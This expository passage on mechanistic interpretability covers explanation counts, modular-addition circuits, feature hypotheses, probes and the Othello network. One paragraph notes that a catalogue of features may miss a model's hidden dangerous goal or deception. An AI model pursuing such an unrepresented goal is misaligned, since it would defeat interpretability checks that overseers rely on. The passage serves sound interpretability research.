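The experiments do show one difference between trained and untrained networks. Sutter and colleagues tested the largest Pythia model at different points in its training. The most complex map, with eight layers, scored almost perfectly throughout. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later in training, and linear maps came close only once training was complete, roughly in step with the model's own performance. As the model learned the task, the map had to do less of the computation.

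### Forty-five thousand explanations of one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) show in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that rival explanations are plentiful even without exotic maps or any rotation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 when two inputs differ and 0 when they match (the equality comparison with its answers reversed). The network is small enough that they could go through its possible explanations one by one.

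Interpretability researchers often first look for a part of a network that reproduces a behaviour on its own, and then ask what its units compute. Méloux and colleagues found 85 parts of one network that each compute XOR perfectly. Each part had an average of 535.8 consistent labellings of its units as logic gates, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

One unit can get several labels. Suppose a unit adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1, so its value is 0, 1 or 2. If we count only 0 as "off", the unit computes "at least one input is 1". If we count both 0 and 1 as "off", the same addition computes "both inputs are 1".

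Other researchers begin with an algorithm and look for a place in the network that responds to interventions as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tested only two algorithms for XOR and found 159 places where one or the other passed every interchange intervention. This count excludes narrower versions of the same places.

When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 by the first method and from 8 to 3,700 by the second. None of the trained networks had exactly one explanation by the first method, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match by the second.

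Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. The number may therefore also be lower in large models, which have to use the same units for many tasks. However, when Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, its last few layers alone contained 3,209 parts that could each perform those layers' computation.

The counts exaggerate how much the explanations conflict. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. But a network may run the same algorithm in two places, so both explanations may be right. Explanations that name different algorithms are harder to reconcile. Still, a unit that adds its inputs distinguishes all three sums, so both ways of dividing its values capture real differences. If the next layer responds to only one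 of these divisions, the other doesn't affect what that layer does.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* treats whether evidence singles out one explanation as a question about what we can recover, "not about what entities exist". It compares explanations to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at them and weighing them won't tell them apart, but a magnet will. Some of the 45,543 explanations may differ in a similar way, and further interventions would separate them. Others may describe the same facts in different ways, leaving nothing further to discover. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but predict the same experimental results.

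### Allowing only linear maps

An obvious remedy for the problems caused by powerful maps is to allow only linear ones. This would exclude the numbering trick in the proof. It would also exclude the second circuit, because we cannot tell whether D₁ and D₂ are equal from a weighted sum of them. Another reason for the restriction is that each layer of a network begins by forming weighted sums of the previous layer's values, so the next layer can also read any variable that we can read with a weighted sum.

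The restriction to linear maps rests on an unproven assumption about how networks store information. Róbert Csordás and colleagues found in 2024 that the assumption fails for small networks trained to repeat a sequence of symbols. Those networks used a direction for each symbol and recorded the symbol's position by the size of the value along that direction. For example, if 1 meant first place, 0.1 second and 0.01 third, then 1.01 would mean that the symbol came first and third. A weighted sum can recover 1.01, but separating the two positions takes a non-linear step. Geiger and colleagues know of no case where a language model trained in the usual way stores a causal variable non-linearly, but researchers who use only linear maps would have trouble finding one.

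Sutter and colleagues find the linear restriction appealing because the linear maps' scores tracked the model's performance in the Pythia experiment, but they admit they can't turn this into a formal argument. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model, which suggests that even they can learn part of the task. Méloux and colleagues used no rotations at all, so allowing only linear maps would not have reduced their count of explanations. The restriction can prevent a map from doing most of the computation, but it can't guarantee a unique explanation.

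### Fixing the content first

Another remedy is to decide what a network's states are about before deciding which algorithm it runs. Jerry Fodor's slogan was "no computation without representation". On this view, a map is acceptable only if it pairs the algorithm's variables with states that already have the right content.

Sutter and colleagues hold the content of the inputs and outputs fixed in their theorem, but this does not determine the content of the states in between. That content would have to come from something other than the algorithm, and Geiger and colleagues point out that it cannot come from causal role. If a state's content comes from its place in an algorithm, and a network implements every algorithm for its task, then the network's states have far too many contents.

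Shea's account offers an independent source, since it requires that learning or design has stabilised the performance of a task. This excludes the untrained Pythia models, because neither learning nor design has shaped them to keep track of names. The requirement doesn't by itself exclude a strange map on a trained network. In the numbering trick, the first coordinate correlates perfectly with every fact about the input, so any content would fit. We would need to add that the network uses the correlation or, as Heemskerk puts it, that its later stages can decode the state. That would exclude the numbering trick because the later layers do nothing with the numbers as such.

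But the added requirement concerns which states the later layers can read, and we can state it without mentioning content. Someone who shares Egan's view could include it in the theory proper and still treat content as a gloss. The triviality results are a greater problem for Egan if no such requirement is adequate, because she holds that the theory proper specifies an algorithm before anyone mentions content. If the network's operations left the choice of algorithm completely open, and only content could settle it, then content would be part of the explanation.

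### Accepting cheap implementation

A third response, from Geiger and colleagues, is to accept that a network implements an algorithm whenever some translation makes the algorithm an abstraction of it, however contrived the translation. They understand causal explanation as showing what would happen if we changed something, and the translation does this by supplying, for every change to the algorithm, an operation on the network with the right effect. These operations also let us change one variable without disturbing the others. The theorem can then be seen as useful, because its proof shows how to control the network in the terms of any suitable algorithm.

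The recipe is much less useful than it sounds, because to follow it we must already know the algorithm's output in every case and which activations make the network produce each output. Sutter and colleagues describe the construction as an extreme form of overfitting, in which a model fits the cases it has seen without capturing any general pattern.

Geiger and colleagues agree that many true claims of implementation explain very little. They argue that a good explanation must also help us predict what a system will do in cases we haven't examined, including after further training. The stone example fails this requirement because the match between temperatures and colours implies nothing about what happens at 14 degrees until someone adds an entry for it.

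The requirement also distinguishes the two circuits. Suppose one learner uses the first circuit, another uses the second, and both then learn to tell whether two arrows point the same way. The first learner already has a step that compares the results of two comparisons, so we would expect it to handle a pair of shapes and a pair of arrows. We have less reason to expect this of the second learner, because it works out its answer from all four objects at once. The learners differ in this way even though a translation turns one circuit into the other on the original inputs.

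A result from Sutter and colleagues supports the requirement. Their maps for the Pythia models worked on new sentences, but in a further experiment they tested a map on names that hadn't appeared in its training, and it scored low. The map had apparently learned something about particular names instead of finding a variable for their order. If a model handles unfamiliar names well, such a failure would count against the map and not the model. A test with familiar names would have missed the problem, so it matters a great deal how far the new cases differ from the old ones.

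Geiger and colleagues expect a map to carry over to new cases if it relies on states that are native to how the system works. When arrows replace faces, the network itself has to put the right state in the right place, and it is unlikely to do so for a state that only a contrived map can pick out. It may be a good guess that the native states of a given kind of network are those a linear map can pick out, but the best guess may differ for brains.

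Claims about representation face a problem if a network can easily count as implementing an algorithm and a state gets its content from its role in that algorithm. An untrained Pythia model would then already represent the order of the names in sentences it cannot complete. Geiger and colleagues avoid this conclusion by conceding that causal role alone is not enough when we want to explain behaviour in new cases.

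## Reverse-engineered networks: what remains to be said when the operations are known

Researchers have worked out step by step how a few small networks reach their answers. If a claim about features involves anything beyond a network's operations, that should be easiest to notice in these networks, because their operations are largely known.

### Adding numbers on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113. This is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 50 is 37. The network receives symbols for two numbers and an equals sign, and scores each of the 113 possible answers. The symbols are arbitrary codes, so nothing in the code for 100 shows that it is more than 50. Training used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised these, but it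 needed about 10,000 passes through them to get nearly all the other pairs right. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

Nanda and colleagues found that the network places each number on a circle and adds angles. For a whole number k, called a frequency, the number a gets an angle of k × a/113 of a full turn. We can write this angle as wa, where w is 2πk/113. The network holds the cosine and sine of each angle, which are the coordinates of a point on the circle, and combines them according to two identities from school trigonometry:

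- cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
- sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

For k = 14 and the sum 100 + 50, the angle for 100 is 1,400/113 of a turn, which leaves 44/113, or about 140 degrees, after twelve full turns. The angle for 50 leaves 22/113, or about 70 degrees. The first identity gives (−0.77 × 0.34) − (0.64 × 0.94) = −0.86, which is the cosine of about 210 degrees, or 66/113 of a turn. 37 has the same angle, because 14 × 37 = 518, and 518/113 leaves 66/113 after four full turns.

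The network then scores each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 if c is correct. One frequency is not enough to pick out the answer. With k = 14, the wrong answer 45 scores 0.998, because it is 8 too high and 14 × 8 is one short of 113. The network adds the scores for the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the correct answer, 37, would score 5 and 45 would score 1.4.

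Several tests support this account. Nanda and colleagues found ten directions in the layer before the scores, one for the cosine and one for the sine at each frequency. The predicted formulas accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation along these directions. Removing everything else from the layer halved the network's loss, which measures how badly its scores fit the right answers. Removing only the ten directions made the network do worse than guessing.

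It was still unclear how most of the 512 hidden units could behave roughly as if they multiplied sines and cosines, when each unit can only add its weighted inputs and apply ReLU. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, credit later work by Yip and colleagues with the explanation that the units together approximate an integral, much as adding up thin strips approximates the area under a curve.

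### What the word "represent" adds to the arithmetic

Nanda and colleagues write that the ten directions "represent" the cosines and sines of w(a + b). Arithmetically, this means that a certain weighted sum of the hidden units is close to, for example, 44.1 × cos(w(a + b)) at frequency 14, for every pair of inputs. Someone can state this arithmetical fact and the causal effect of removing the directions without using the word "represent", and lose very little.

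The word does suggest that the network's target is the exact cosine and that the remaining few per cent of variation is error. The loss partly supports this, since it fell when the researchers removed the remainder. But that makes the remainder an error relative to the task of adding, which the researchers chose.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the same network more ambitiously, as using an algorithm based on "representing numbers as rotations". This claim is about numbers, but the weights do not determine which number each symbol stands for. Suppose we double the number attached to every symbol and subtract 113 where necessary. The symbols for 100, 50 and 37 now stand for 87, 100 and 74, and 87 + 100 is 74 on the 113-hour clock. The relabelled network still adds correctly, although frequency 14 has become frequency 7. The original labels come from the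 people who wrote the training data, just as Geiger and colleagues stipulate what the inputs of the equality network stand for.

A relabelling can even turn multiplication into addition. On a clock with seven hours, the powers of 3 from 3¹ to 3⁶ are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. To multiply 6 by 5, we can add their exponents, 3 and 5, to get 8. Since the powers repeat after six steps, 3⁸ equals 3², so the answer is 2. This is correct because 30 is 2 more than a multiple of 7.

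Earlier researchers studying networks that multiply looked for waves in the activations with the numbers in their usual order. They found so many frequencies that the networks seemed to use a different and less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) arranges the numbers by exponent instead, and only a few frequencies remain. Reordering the numbers doesn't change the activations, but most orders would not have produced so simple a pattern, so the choice is not just a matter of taste. The new order reveals that the network multiplies by adding exponents, which is a discovery about its operations.

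Networks can also compute the same sums in different ways. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric identities in a network that produces its answers as images. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that changing the training settings led to different circuits, and proposes a more abstract algorithm they share. Whether these networks "represent numbers in the same way" therefore depends on how much detail we include in the description.

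### Three accounts of networks that combine rearrangements

Addition modulo 113 is an example of a group, a set of items with a rule for combining them in which every step can be undone. The 120 ways to rearrange five cards also form a group, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. Three teams studied small networks trained to combine these rearrangements, and each team explained them differently.

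Chughtai, Chan and Nanda extended the idea of adding angles in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023). Each rearrangement can be assigned a matrix, a square grid of numbers, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined rearrangement. They proposed that the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them, and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer. They proposed this partly because each hidden unit's weights are combinations of the entries in a single family of such matrices.

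Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same set-up but found no evidence that the network multiplies matrices, except in a simple case where each "matrix" is just 1 or −1. In their account, a typical unit helps to test where one card goes. Their example can be put as follows. A unit helps to test whether the card in place 5 ends up in place 1. The first rearrangement moves this card to some place i, and the second moves whatever is in some place j to place 1. The card therefore ends up in place 1 exactly when i and j are the same. The unit adds a number that depends on i to a number that depends on j:

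| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number if this place is i | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Number if this place is j | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The sum is zero exactly when i equals j. If i is 4 and j is 2, the sum is 4, and the unit's positive output means that the card went elsewhere. If i is 2 and j is 4, the sum is −4, which ReLU turns into 0, so another unit with the signs reversed has to detect this case. There are 25 such tests, one for each pair of places, and together they identify any rearrangement. Mathematicians call the set of rearrangements that pass such a test a coset.

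Stander and colleagues tested this account by altering the networks. They replaced ReLU with the absolute value function, so that a single unit would respond to every non-zero sum. Accuracy stayed perfect across the 128 networks, and the loss fell. Reversing the sign of both numbers made no difference, but reversing only one reduced accuracy to zero.

Wu and colleagues concluded that both teams had described individual units correctly but had missed how the units work together. They picture the five places as five evenly spaced points in a four-dimensional space, which the matrices move onto one another. With four cards, the points would be the corners of a tetrahedron. Measuring the five points along a line gives five numbers, such as 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. In the networks that fit their account, a group of units covering all 25 pairs of places uses the same line and therefore the same five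 numbers. As a result, the scores depend only on how a proposed answer differs from the correct one, whichever two rearrangements the network combines.

This also explains why, in the earlier results, the networks learned one family of four-by-four matrices much more often than another. Wu and colleagues point out that a complete group needs at least 25 units for the common family and 100 for the rare one.

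### Testing whether an explanation is complete

Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by turning them into proofs about how accurate the networks are. They construct an idealised network that follows an explanation exactly, then calculate how far the real network's scores can differ from the ideal ones. If the idealised network always puts the correct answer ahead by more than this difference, the real network must get it right too. Running the real network on all 14,400 pairs of inputs would also give its accuracy, so the explanation has to make the check faster. Under their own explanation, one pair is enough to check the idealised network, because all pairs behave alike.

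Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on the five-card task. The coset explanation guaranteed no accuracy above 0% for any of them. Their own account guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of the networks but nothing for about half. In many of the failures, the units did not share a single list of numbers, or some of the 25 pairs were missing.

A guarantee of 0% does not refute the coset explanation. The proof must allow for the worst case wherever an explanation leaves something open, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions may have been harsher than necessary. But when they repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network that the coset explanation could not fit, the results again supported that explanation. The results of many interventions can therefore support an explanation that leaves out much of how a network works.

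The dispute was partly about the network's operations, including whether it multiplies matrices and whether its units share a list of numbers. But some of the apparent disagreement came from describing the same weights in two ways. Wu and colleagues proved that the numbers a unit assigns to one of its inputs have the form their paper describes if and only if those numbers have both of the properties the other teams had noticed. The same unit can have weights that combine matrix entries and also register where a card goes.

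The teams also disagreed about what the networks represent, but they didn't need a theory of content to make progress. The claim that a network represents rearrangements as matrices was testable because it implied that the network multiplies those matrices. If two teams agreed on every operation and disagreed only about whether a unit represents a matrix entry or a card's position, none of these tests could show which team was right.

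Stander and colleagues still needed labels to find the mechanism. They sorted each unit's values by the structure of the rearrangements that the input symbols stood for, and without those labels the values would have looked random. This fits Richmond's view that researchers use one domain as a model of another.

### The strong feature hypothesis

All 100 networks had both properties that the earlier teams found in single units. Researchers could therefore label the units correctly and still not understand the overall workings of about half the networks. This is a small-scale example of a problem that Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind writing in a personal capacity, had raised about large models.

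Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguishes two versions of the linear representation hypothesis. He calls a direction an "atom" and reserves "feature" for what the atom stands for, such as a property of the input or some other variable in the computation. The weak version holds that a network represents some or many of the features it uses with directions, and the strong version extends this to all or nearly all of them. A separate assumption, which he calls monosemanticity, is that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand in isolation. The strong feature hypothesis combines this assumption with the strong version, and it implies that a large enough catalogue of labelled directions would completely describe the model.

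The modular-addition network is a favourable case for the strong version, because ten directions carry nearly everything the network needs for its scores. But a direction labelled "cosine of w(a + b) at frequency 14" makes little sense alone, because it doesn't identify a position on the circle without the matching sine. In a later comment, Smith cites evidence that some features need more than one dimension. A list of the ten directions also leaves out how the network gets from the separate angles for a and b to the angle for their sum. Similarly, Smith points out that finding a direction that is active on Arabic text doesn't show whether the network recognises Arabic by its alphabet alone or also by its grammar.

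One of his examples is a loop counter, which a program uses to track how many times it has repeated a step. The counter matters to the computation, but it corresponds to nothing in the input or output. If a network had such a counter, researchers who only looked at which texts activated it would probably find no pattern. This is a problem for the monosemanticity assumption but not for the strong linear representation hypothesis, because the counter could still have its own direction.

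Smith's example against the strong hypothesis is AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Suppose it chooses move A over move B because a search 200 moves deep found better positions after A. A variable eventually records the choice, but no single state has to contain the reason for it. Even if the reason is spread over the explicit values that the search assigns to positions, a catalogue of the program's states would not contain the reason as an entry, so Smith's argument still holds. He doubts that language models contain a literal search of this kind, and uses the example only to show that a system can act for a reason that it doesn't represent in one place.

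### Explicit and tacit representation

Smith takes this argument from Daniel Dennett's essay "Styles of Mental Representation". A system represents something explicitly if one of its working parts stands for that thing, as a spreadsheet cell stands for a price. It represents something tacitly if it behaves accordingly but no part stands for that thing. Dennett thought many cognitive scientists and philosophers wrongly assumed that all representation had to be explicit.

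He argued that a thinker cannot do everything by consulting internal representations. Suppose a chess player chooses a legal move by consulting a mental picture of the board. The player then has to know which moves are legal on the mental board, which is almost the same problem again. Even if the player's head contained a written rule for the knight, something would have to apply it. To avoid an endless series of rules for applying rules, some process must work correctly without consulting a rule.

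Units 3 and 4 of the equality network explicitly represent, at most, whether the faces match. No activation represents the rule that the answer is "same" when the two comparisons agree. The network follows that rule because of how its weights combine the results of the comparisons. In the modular-addition network, no state represents the number 113, although every frequency is a multiple of 1/113 of a turn.

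A claim of tacit representation is therefore closer to an operational description than a claim of explicit representation. A tacit representation has no particular state to examine or overwrite, so Harding's tests, which examine what information a pattern of activations carries and what the pattern does, cannot be applied. Someone who says that the network tacitly represents 113 may mean only that it adds correctly on a 113-hour clock. Smith notes that some definitions reserve "representation" for the explicit kind.

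The failure of the strong hypothesis would not by itself show that the missing knowledge is tacit. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, argues that networks may use several kinds of vehicle. For example, some content may lie in the relations between activations, provided that the network has an operation that uses those relations. Transformers have one, since they compare activations to decide which words to attend to. Such knowledge could be explicit without having a direction of its own. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) asks whether networks contain more structure than an unordered collection of features. "The dog bites the man" and "the man bites the dog" involve the same animal, person and action, so a network that distinguishes them must also encode who does what.

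Even if a network stores a feature as a direction, the next layer may not be able to read it with a weighted sum. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, split the linear representation hypothesis into the claim that networks store features as directions and the claim that a weighted sum is enough to recover them. Classical results show that if at most k of m features are present at once, a number of neurons proportional to k × log(m/k) is enough to store them. With k = 10, going from a thousand to a million features multiplies this number by only 2.5. But recovering the features from that many neurons may take a non-linear procedure.

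### What an incomplete catalogue can do

Smith does not want researchers to stop looking for features. His 2024 essay considers the weak hypothesis well supported, because researchers have found many directions, such as the Golden Gate Bridge direction, that track recognisable things and affect what models do. He qualified this in a later comment, saying the evidence uncontroversially shows that networks represent some things by directions, but that "many" may have been a leap.

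Whether an incomplete catalogue of a model's features matters depends on what researchers use it for. They can show that a model has a state associated with deception by finding one. But checking every entry shows that a model has no dangerous goal only if they know that such a goal would appear in the catalogue. A bacterium survives and reproduces well without an internal state that represents either goal. If a model pursued a dangerous goal in the same way, it could be dangerous even if every entry were harmless.

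The hypothesis is hard to test while "feature" remains vague. One reader objected that researchers cannot tell with existing techniques whether the strong linear hypothesis is false, or true but with many directions that humans cannot understand. Smith replied that researchers could look for a mechanism that clearly contributes to the computation but is hard to describe as an operation on directions. Another reader suggested that ordinary layers with ReLU are already such mechanisms. Smith agreed that this was the most straightforward reading, but said that according to an influential theory, whatever did not fit the directions was noise. The modular-addition network supports that theory to some extent, since removing what did not fit the directions reduced the network's loss, but the steps that produce the directions still need a separate explanation.

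At the end of 2025, Smith reviewed his essay for the annual review of the online forum LessWrong and wrote that he should have been more confident and said that the hypothesis is wrong. He now thinks that a version of Dennett's regress was always fatal to it: if a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, how does the feature understand the concept? This is a good objection to the claim that a labelled direction explains understanding, but it is less effective against the claim only that later layers use the direction, because the later units in the equality network use h₃ and h₄ without understanding anything.

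Smith also argues that researchers should use function to understand representations, not the reverse. The work on rearrangements supports this, since researchers made progress by asking how the units combined. He reports that people still find sparse autoencoders useful for exploring and debugging models, and thinks they are valuable more as approximations than as a way to find a model's true variables. Barez and colleagues likewise distinguish an "ambitious" approach to interpretability, which aims at complete understanding, from a "pragmatic" one, which judges methods by how well they work on specific safety tasks. An incomplete catalogue of features can serve the pragmatic approach if those features help researchers predict or change what the model does.

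## Readout and intervention experiments: information present and information used

Researchers seldom know a large model's operations as well as they know the modular-addition network's, but they can still record the model's activations and overwrite them. Recording shows what an observer could work out from an internal state, and overwriting shows what the network does differently when that state changes. An observer can sometimes work out information that the network doesn't use, such as the order of the faces in the equality network.

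### How a probe works

A probe is a small model that predicts a property of the input from a network's activations. To train one, researchers run the network on many inputs for which they know the property and record the activations at one layer. They then adjust the probe's weights, while keeping the network's fixed, until the probe's predictions match the known values, and test it on new inputs.

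The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes a weighted sum of the activation values, adds a constant and maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. A probe for the order of the faces could give h₃ a weight of 5 and h₄ a weight of −5. It would output 0.993 for "smiling, then frowning" and 0.007 for the reverse. This probe is almost perfect on faces that differ, even though the network does not use their order.

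A probe can also succeed by computing the answer itself. If we attach a probe with two ReLU units of its own to the raw inputs x₃ and x₄, it can learn to compute the gap between them and so predict whether the faces match, even though the network has not yet compared the two inputs.

Barez and colleagues date the heyday of probing to 2016–2019, when researchers asked whether they could extract syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length from a layer's activations. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a way to measure how much of a probe's success comes from the probe's own learning. They paired the real task of predicting each word's part of speech with a control task in which every word has a randomly chosen tag, so "cat" might always count as a verb and "ran" as an adjective. These tags follow no linguistic rule,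 so a probe can only memorise which word has which tag.

They tried this on ELMo, an early language model, with these results for its first layer:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The two probes are equally good at the real task, but the second is nearly as good at the meaningless one, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence of how ELMo organises parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's accuracy on the two tasks its selectivity. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on the first, but it was more selective there (31.4 points), so it is unclear which layer better represents parts of speech.

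A control task cannot show whether the network uses what a selective probe finds. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with a probe that predicts whether a chatbot will refuse a request. Its success shows that refusal can be decoded from that layer, but not that the model represents or computes refusal there. An earlier layer might encode something else, such as the topic of the request, that affects both the activations and the refusal. They also cite work in which a linear probe was highly accurate, but pushing the activations along the probe's direction did not reliably change behaviour.

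They therefore want researchers to state exactly which quantity they are estimating, and to intervene if the claim is about an effect. One way to intervene is amnesic probing, which Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021. It removes from the activations whatever lets a linear probe predict a property, then measures how much worse the network's own predictions become. Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the network relied on the property.

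### Agreement between models

Researchers also use activations to compare whole networks, as Huh and colleagues did in support of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Such comparisons need a control too, because two unrelated sets of activations can look alike by chance.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two reasons why chance agreement grows with model size. The first is the number of values in an activation. Many common measures combine very many small correlations between the two models' values. In a finite sample, the correlations between unrelated values are not exactly zero, so they add up. For these measures, chance agreement grows roughly in proportion to the number of values divided by the number of inputs.

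The second reason is that researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. With 24 layers in one model and 32 in the other, there are 768 chances of a high score. Adding layers raises the expected maximum even if the models have nothing in common.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling. For pictures and their captions, for example, they pair each picture with a random caption and repeat the comparison, including the search for the best layers. After many shuffles, they set a threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. For a measure with a maximum of 1, a score s from the true pairs becomes (s − τ)/(1 − τ) if it is above the threshold and 0 if it is below. With a threshold of 0.40, a raw score of 0.55 becomes 0.25.

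Gröger and colleagues then repeated the original comparison with 1,024 pairs of images and texts and 204 pairs of vision and language models. On a standard global measure, which compares the overall arrangement of the inputs, the correction reduced the correlation between the models' agreement and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. On a second global measure, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. Both correlations remained positive, but the team found no systematic increase with model size in the corrected global scores.

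A local measure held up much better. It counts how many of each input's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models. Chance alone would produce an overlap of only 10/1,023, or about 1%, however many values the activations have. The correlation with capability stayed near 0.85. The models agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart they are. For example, two models may both place a picture or description of a harbour near one of a beach, but at different distances.

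Gröger and colleagues call their revised claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. It is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis, because two models that agree on the whole arrangement must also agree on neighbours, but not the other way round. Their result removes much of the evidence for global convergence but doesn't show that the Platonic hypothesis is false.

Landau and Keren object that such agreement does not settle what the states are about. They note that the Platonic hypothesis also has a modest reading, in which models converge on a shared statistical model of whatever produces their data. They describe the agreement that survived the correction as involving local, "task-relevant" structures. But Gröger and colleagues compared neighbours without testing whether either model uses them for a task, which would require an intervention.

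### The Othello board

Li and colleagues combined a probe with an intervention on a network they had trained on Othello games. Their study is one of the best-known to use both methods, and Yetman cites the network against the idea that models only memorise. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. To know which moves are legal, a player has to know whose disc, if any, is on each square. The network's training data represented each square only as an arbitrary symbol.

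Li and colleagues trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The best linear probes had an error rate of about 20%, not much better than their roughly 26% on a network with random weights. Probes with a hidden layer had an error rate of 1.7% at the best layer of the trained network, compared with about 25% on the random one. Since these probes did so much worse on the random network, their accuracy on the trained network could not have come from the probes alone.

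The researchers then changed the board state inside the network. They chose a square and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe reported a different state for it, such as white instead of black. They repeated this in later layers, which might otherwise have restored the original state, and let the network predict the next move. If the edited board had ten legal moves, for example, they took the ten moves the network rated most likely and counted how many were illegal and how many legal moves were missing.

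After the edits, the network made an average of 0.12 such errors in predicting the legal moves on the new board, compared with 2.68 without the edits. The edits worked even for boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce, with an average of 0.06 errors instead of 2.59. The network could not have memorised the right moves for those boards, because no game in its training data could have reached them.

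This is much stronger evidence than an accurate probe alone. The state that the probe reads affects the predictions in the way the rules of Othello require for the board it supposedly represents. Ramsey could still call the state a causal mediator, but it has 64 separately adjustable parts whose combined effects follow the rules of the game.

### "Black" and "white" or "mine" and "yours"

The failure of the linear probes suggested that the network stored the board non-linearly. Later in 2023, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg showed that the failure depended on the labels. When they trained linear probes to predict whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), accuracy rose above 99% in the best layers. Adding or subtracting the directions these probes had learned also changed the network's predictions about as effectively as the earlier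 edits had.

To see why the labels matter, suppose the network has a direction along which a square is 1 if the player about to move owns it and −1 if the opponent does:

| Player about to move | Black disc | White disc |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 1 | −1 |
| White | −1 | 1 |

An ownership value of 1 means a black disc on one turn and a white disc on the next, so a linear probe for colour fails even if it can also read whose turn it is. If we write the turn as 1 for Black and −1 for White, the colour is the product of turn and ownership, which no weighted sum can compute. A probe with a hidden layer can compute it. The probe in the first study may therefore have done the last step itself, converting ownership into colour.

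The new labels changed no weights or activations, so in one sense only the interpreters' variable changed. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert between ownership and colour without losing information. But the two descriptions imply different behaviour when the network is edited. Suppose we take the state of a square with a black disc on Black's turn and put it into a run where White is about to move. The network should now treat the disc as the opponent's if the state means "black", and as White's own if it means "mine". Nanda and his co-authors used the same direction for both players' turns, and their edits had the intended effect, which supports "mine". With this encoding, the network can apply the same procedure on every turn instead of a separate one for each colour.

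On Heemskerk's view, content is limited to what later stages can decode, so the first study got the content slightly wrong and the second corrected it. Someone who agrees with Egan can accept the same correction as an improvement to the theory proper and treat "mine" as a gloss.

As with modular addition, the weights do not determine what each symbol stands for. Reflecting the board in its main diagonal leaves Othello's rules and starting position unchanged, so all the probes and edits would work just as well if we relabelled every square as its mirror image.

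### Patching through an inactive pathway

An intervention can also mislead. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023), Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda describe how replacing part of an activation can change a network's behaviour through a pathway the network does not normally use.

A network with three hidden units is enough to show the problem. Let u₁ and u₃ both be copies of the input x, let u₂ always be 0, and let the output be 2u₂ + u₃. The output always equals x because u₃ does. Although u₁ also equals x, it has no effect on the output. Changing u₂ would change the output, but u₂ is 0 for every input.

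Suppose researchers patch the direction that weights u₁ and u₂ equally, copying its value from a run with x = 1 into a run with x = 0. In the first run, the units are (1, 0, 1), so u₁ + u₂ is 1. In the second run, all the units are 0. To raise u₁ + u₂ to 1, the patch adds 0.5 to each of the two units, giving (0.5, 0.5, 0). The output is now 2 × 0.5 + 0 = 1, the same as in the run with x = 1.

The patch passes an interchange test perfectly, although neither u₁ nor u₂ contributes to the network's normal answer. The patch takes information about x from u₁, which the network ignores, and carries it to the output through u₂, which is normally 0. Removing the direction does not expose the problem either, because for x = 1 this leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1) and the output falls from 1 to 0. The problem shows only when u₁ and u₂ are patched separately. Neither patch then has any effect, because the network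 ignores u₁ and u₂ is 0 in both runs.

Makelov and his co-authors found a similar direction in GPT-2, in a task where the model chooses between two names. When they removed the part of the direction that the following weights ignore, most of the effect disappeared. The effect should have remained if it had come from the part the model uses.

Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues replied to Makelov and his co-authors in early 2024. They argued that some intuitive and desirable explanations also meet the technical definition of an illusion used by Makelov's team, so the team's test can reject good explanations. They also attributed the illusions seen in practice to how Makelov's team had trained and evaluated the directions.

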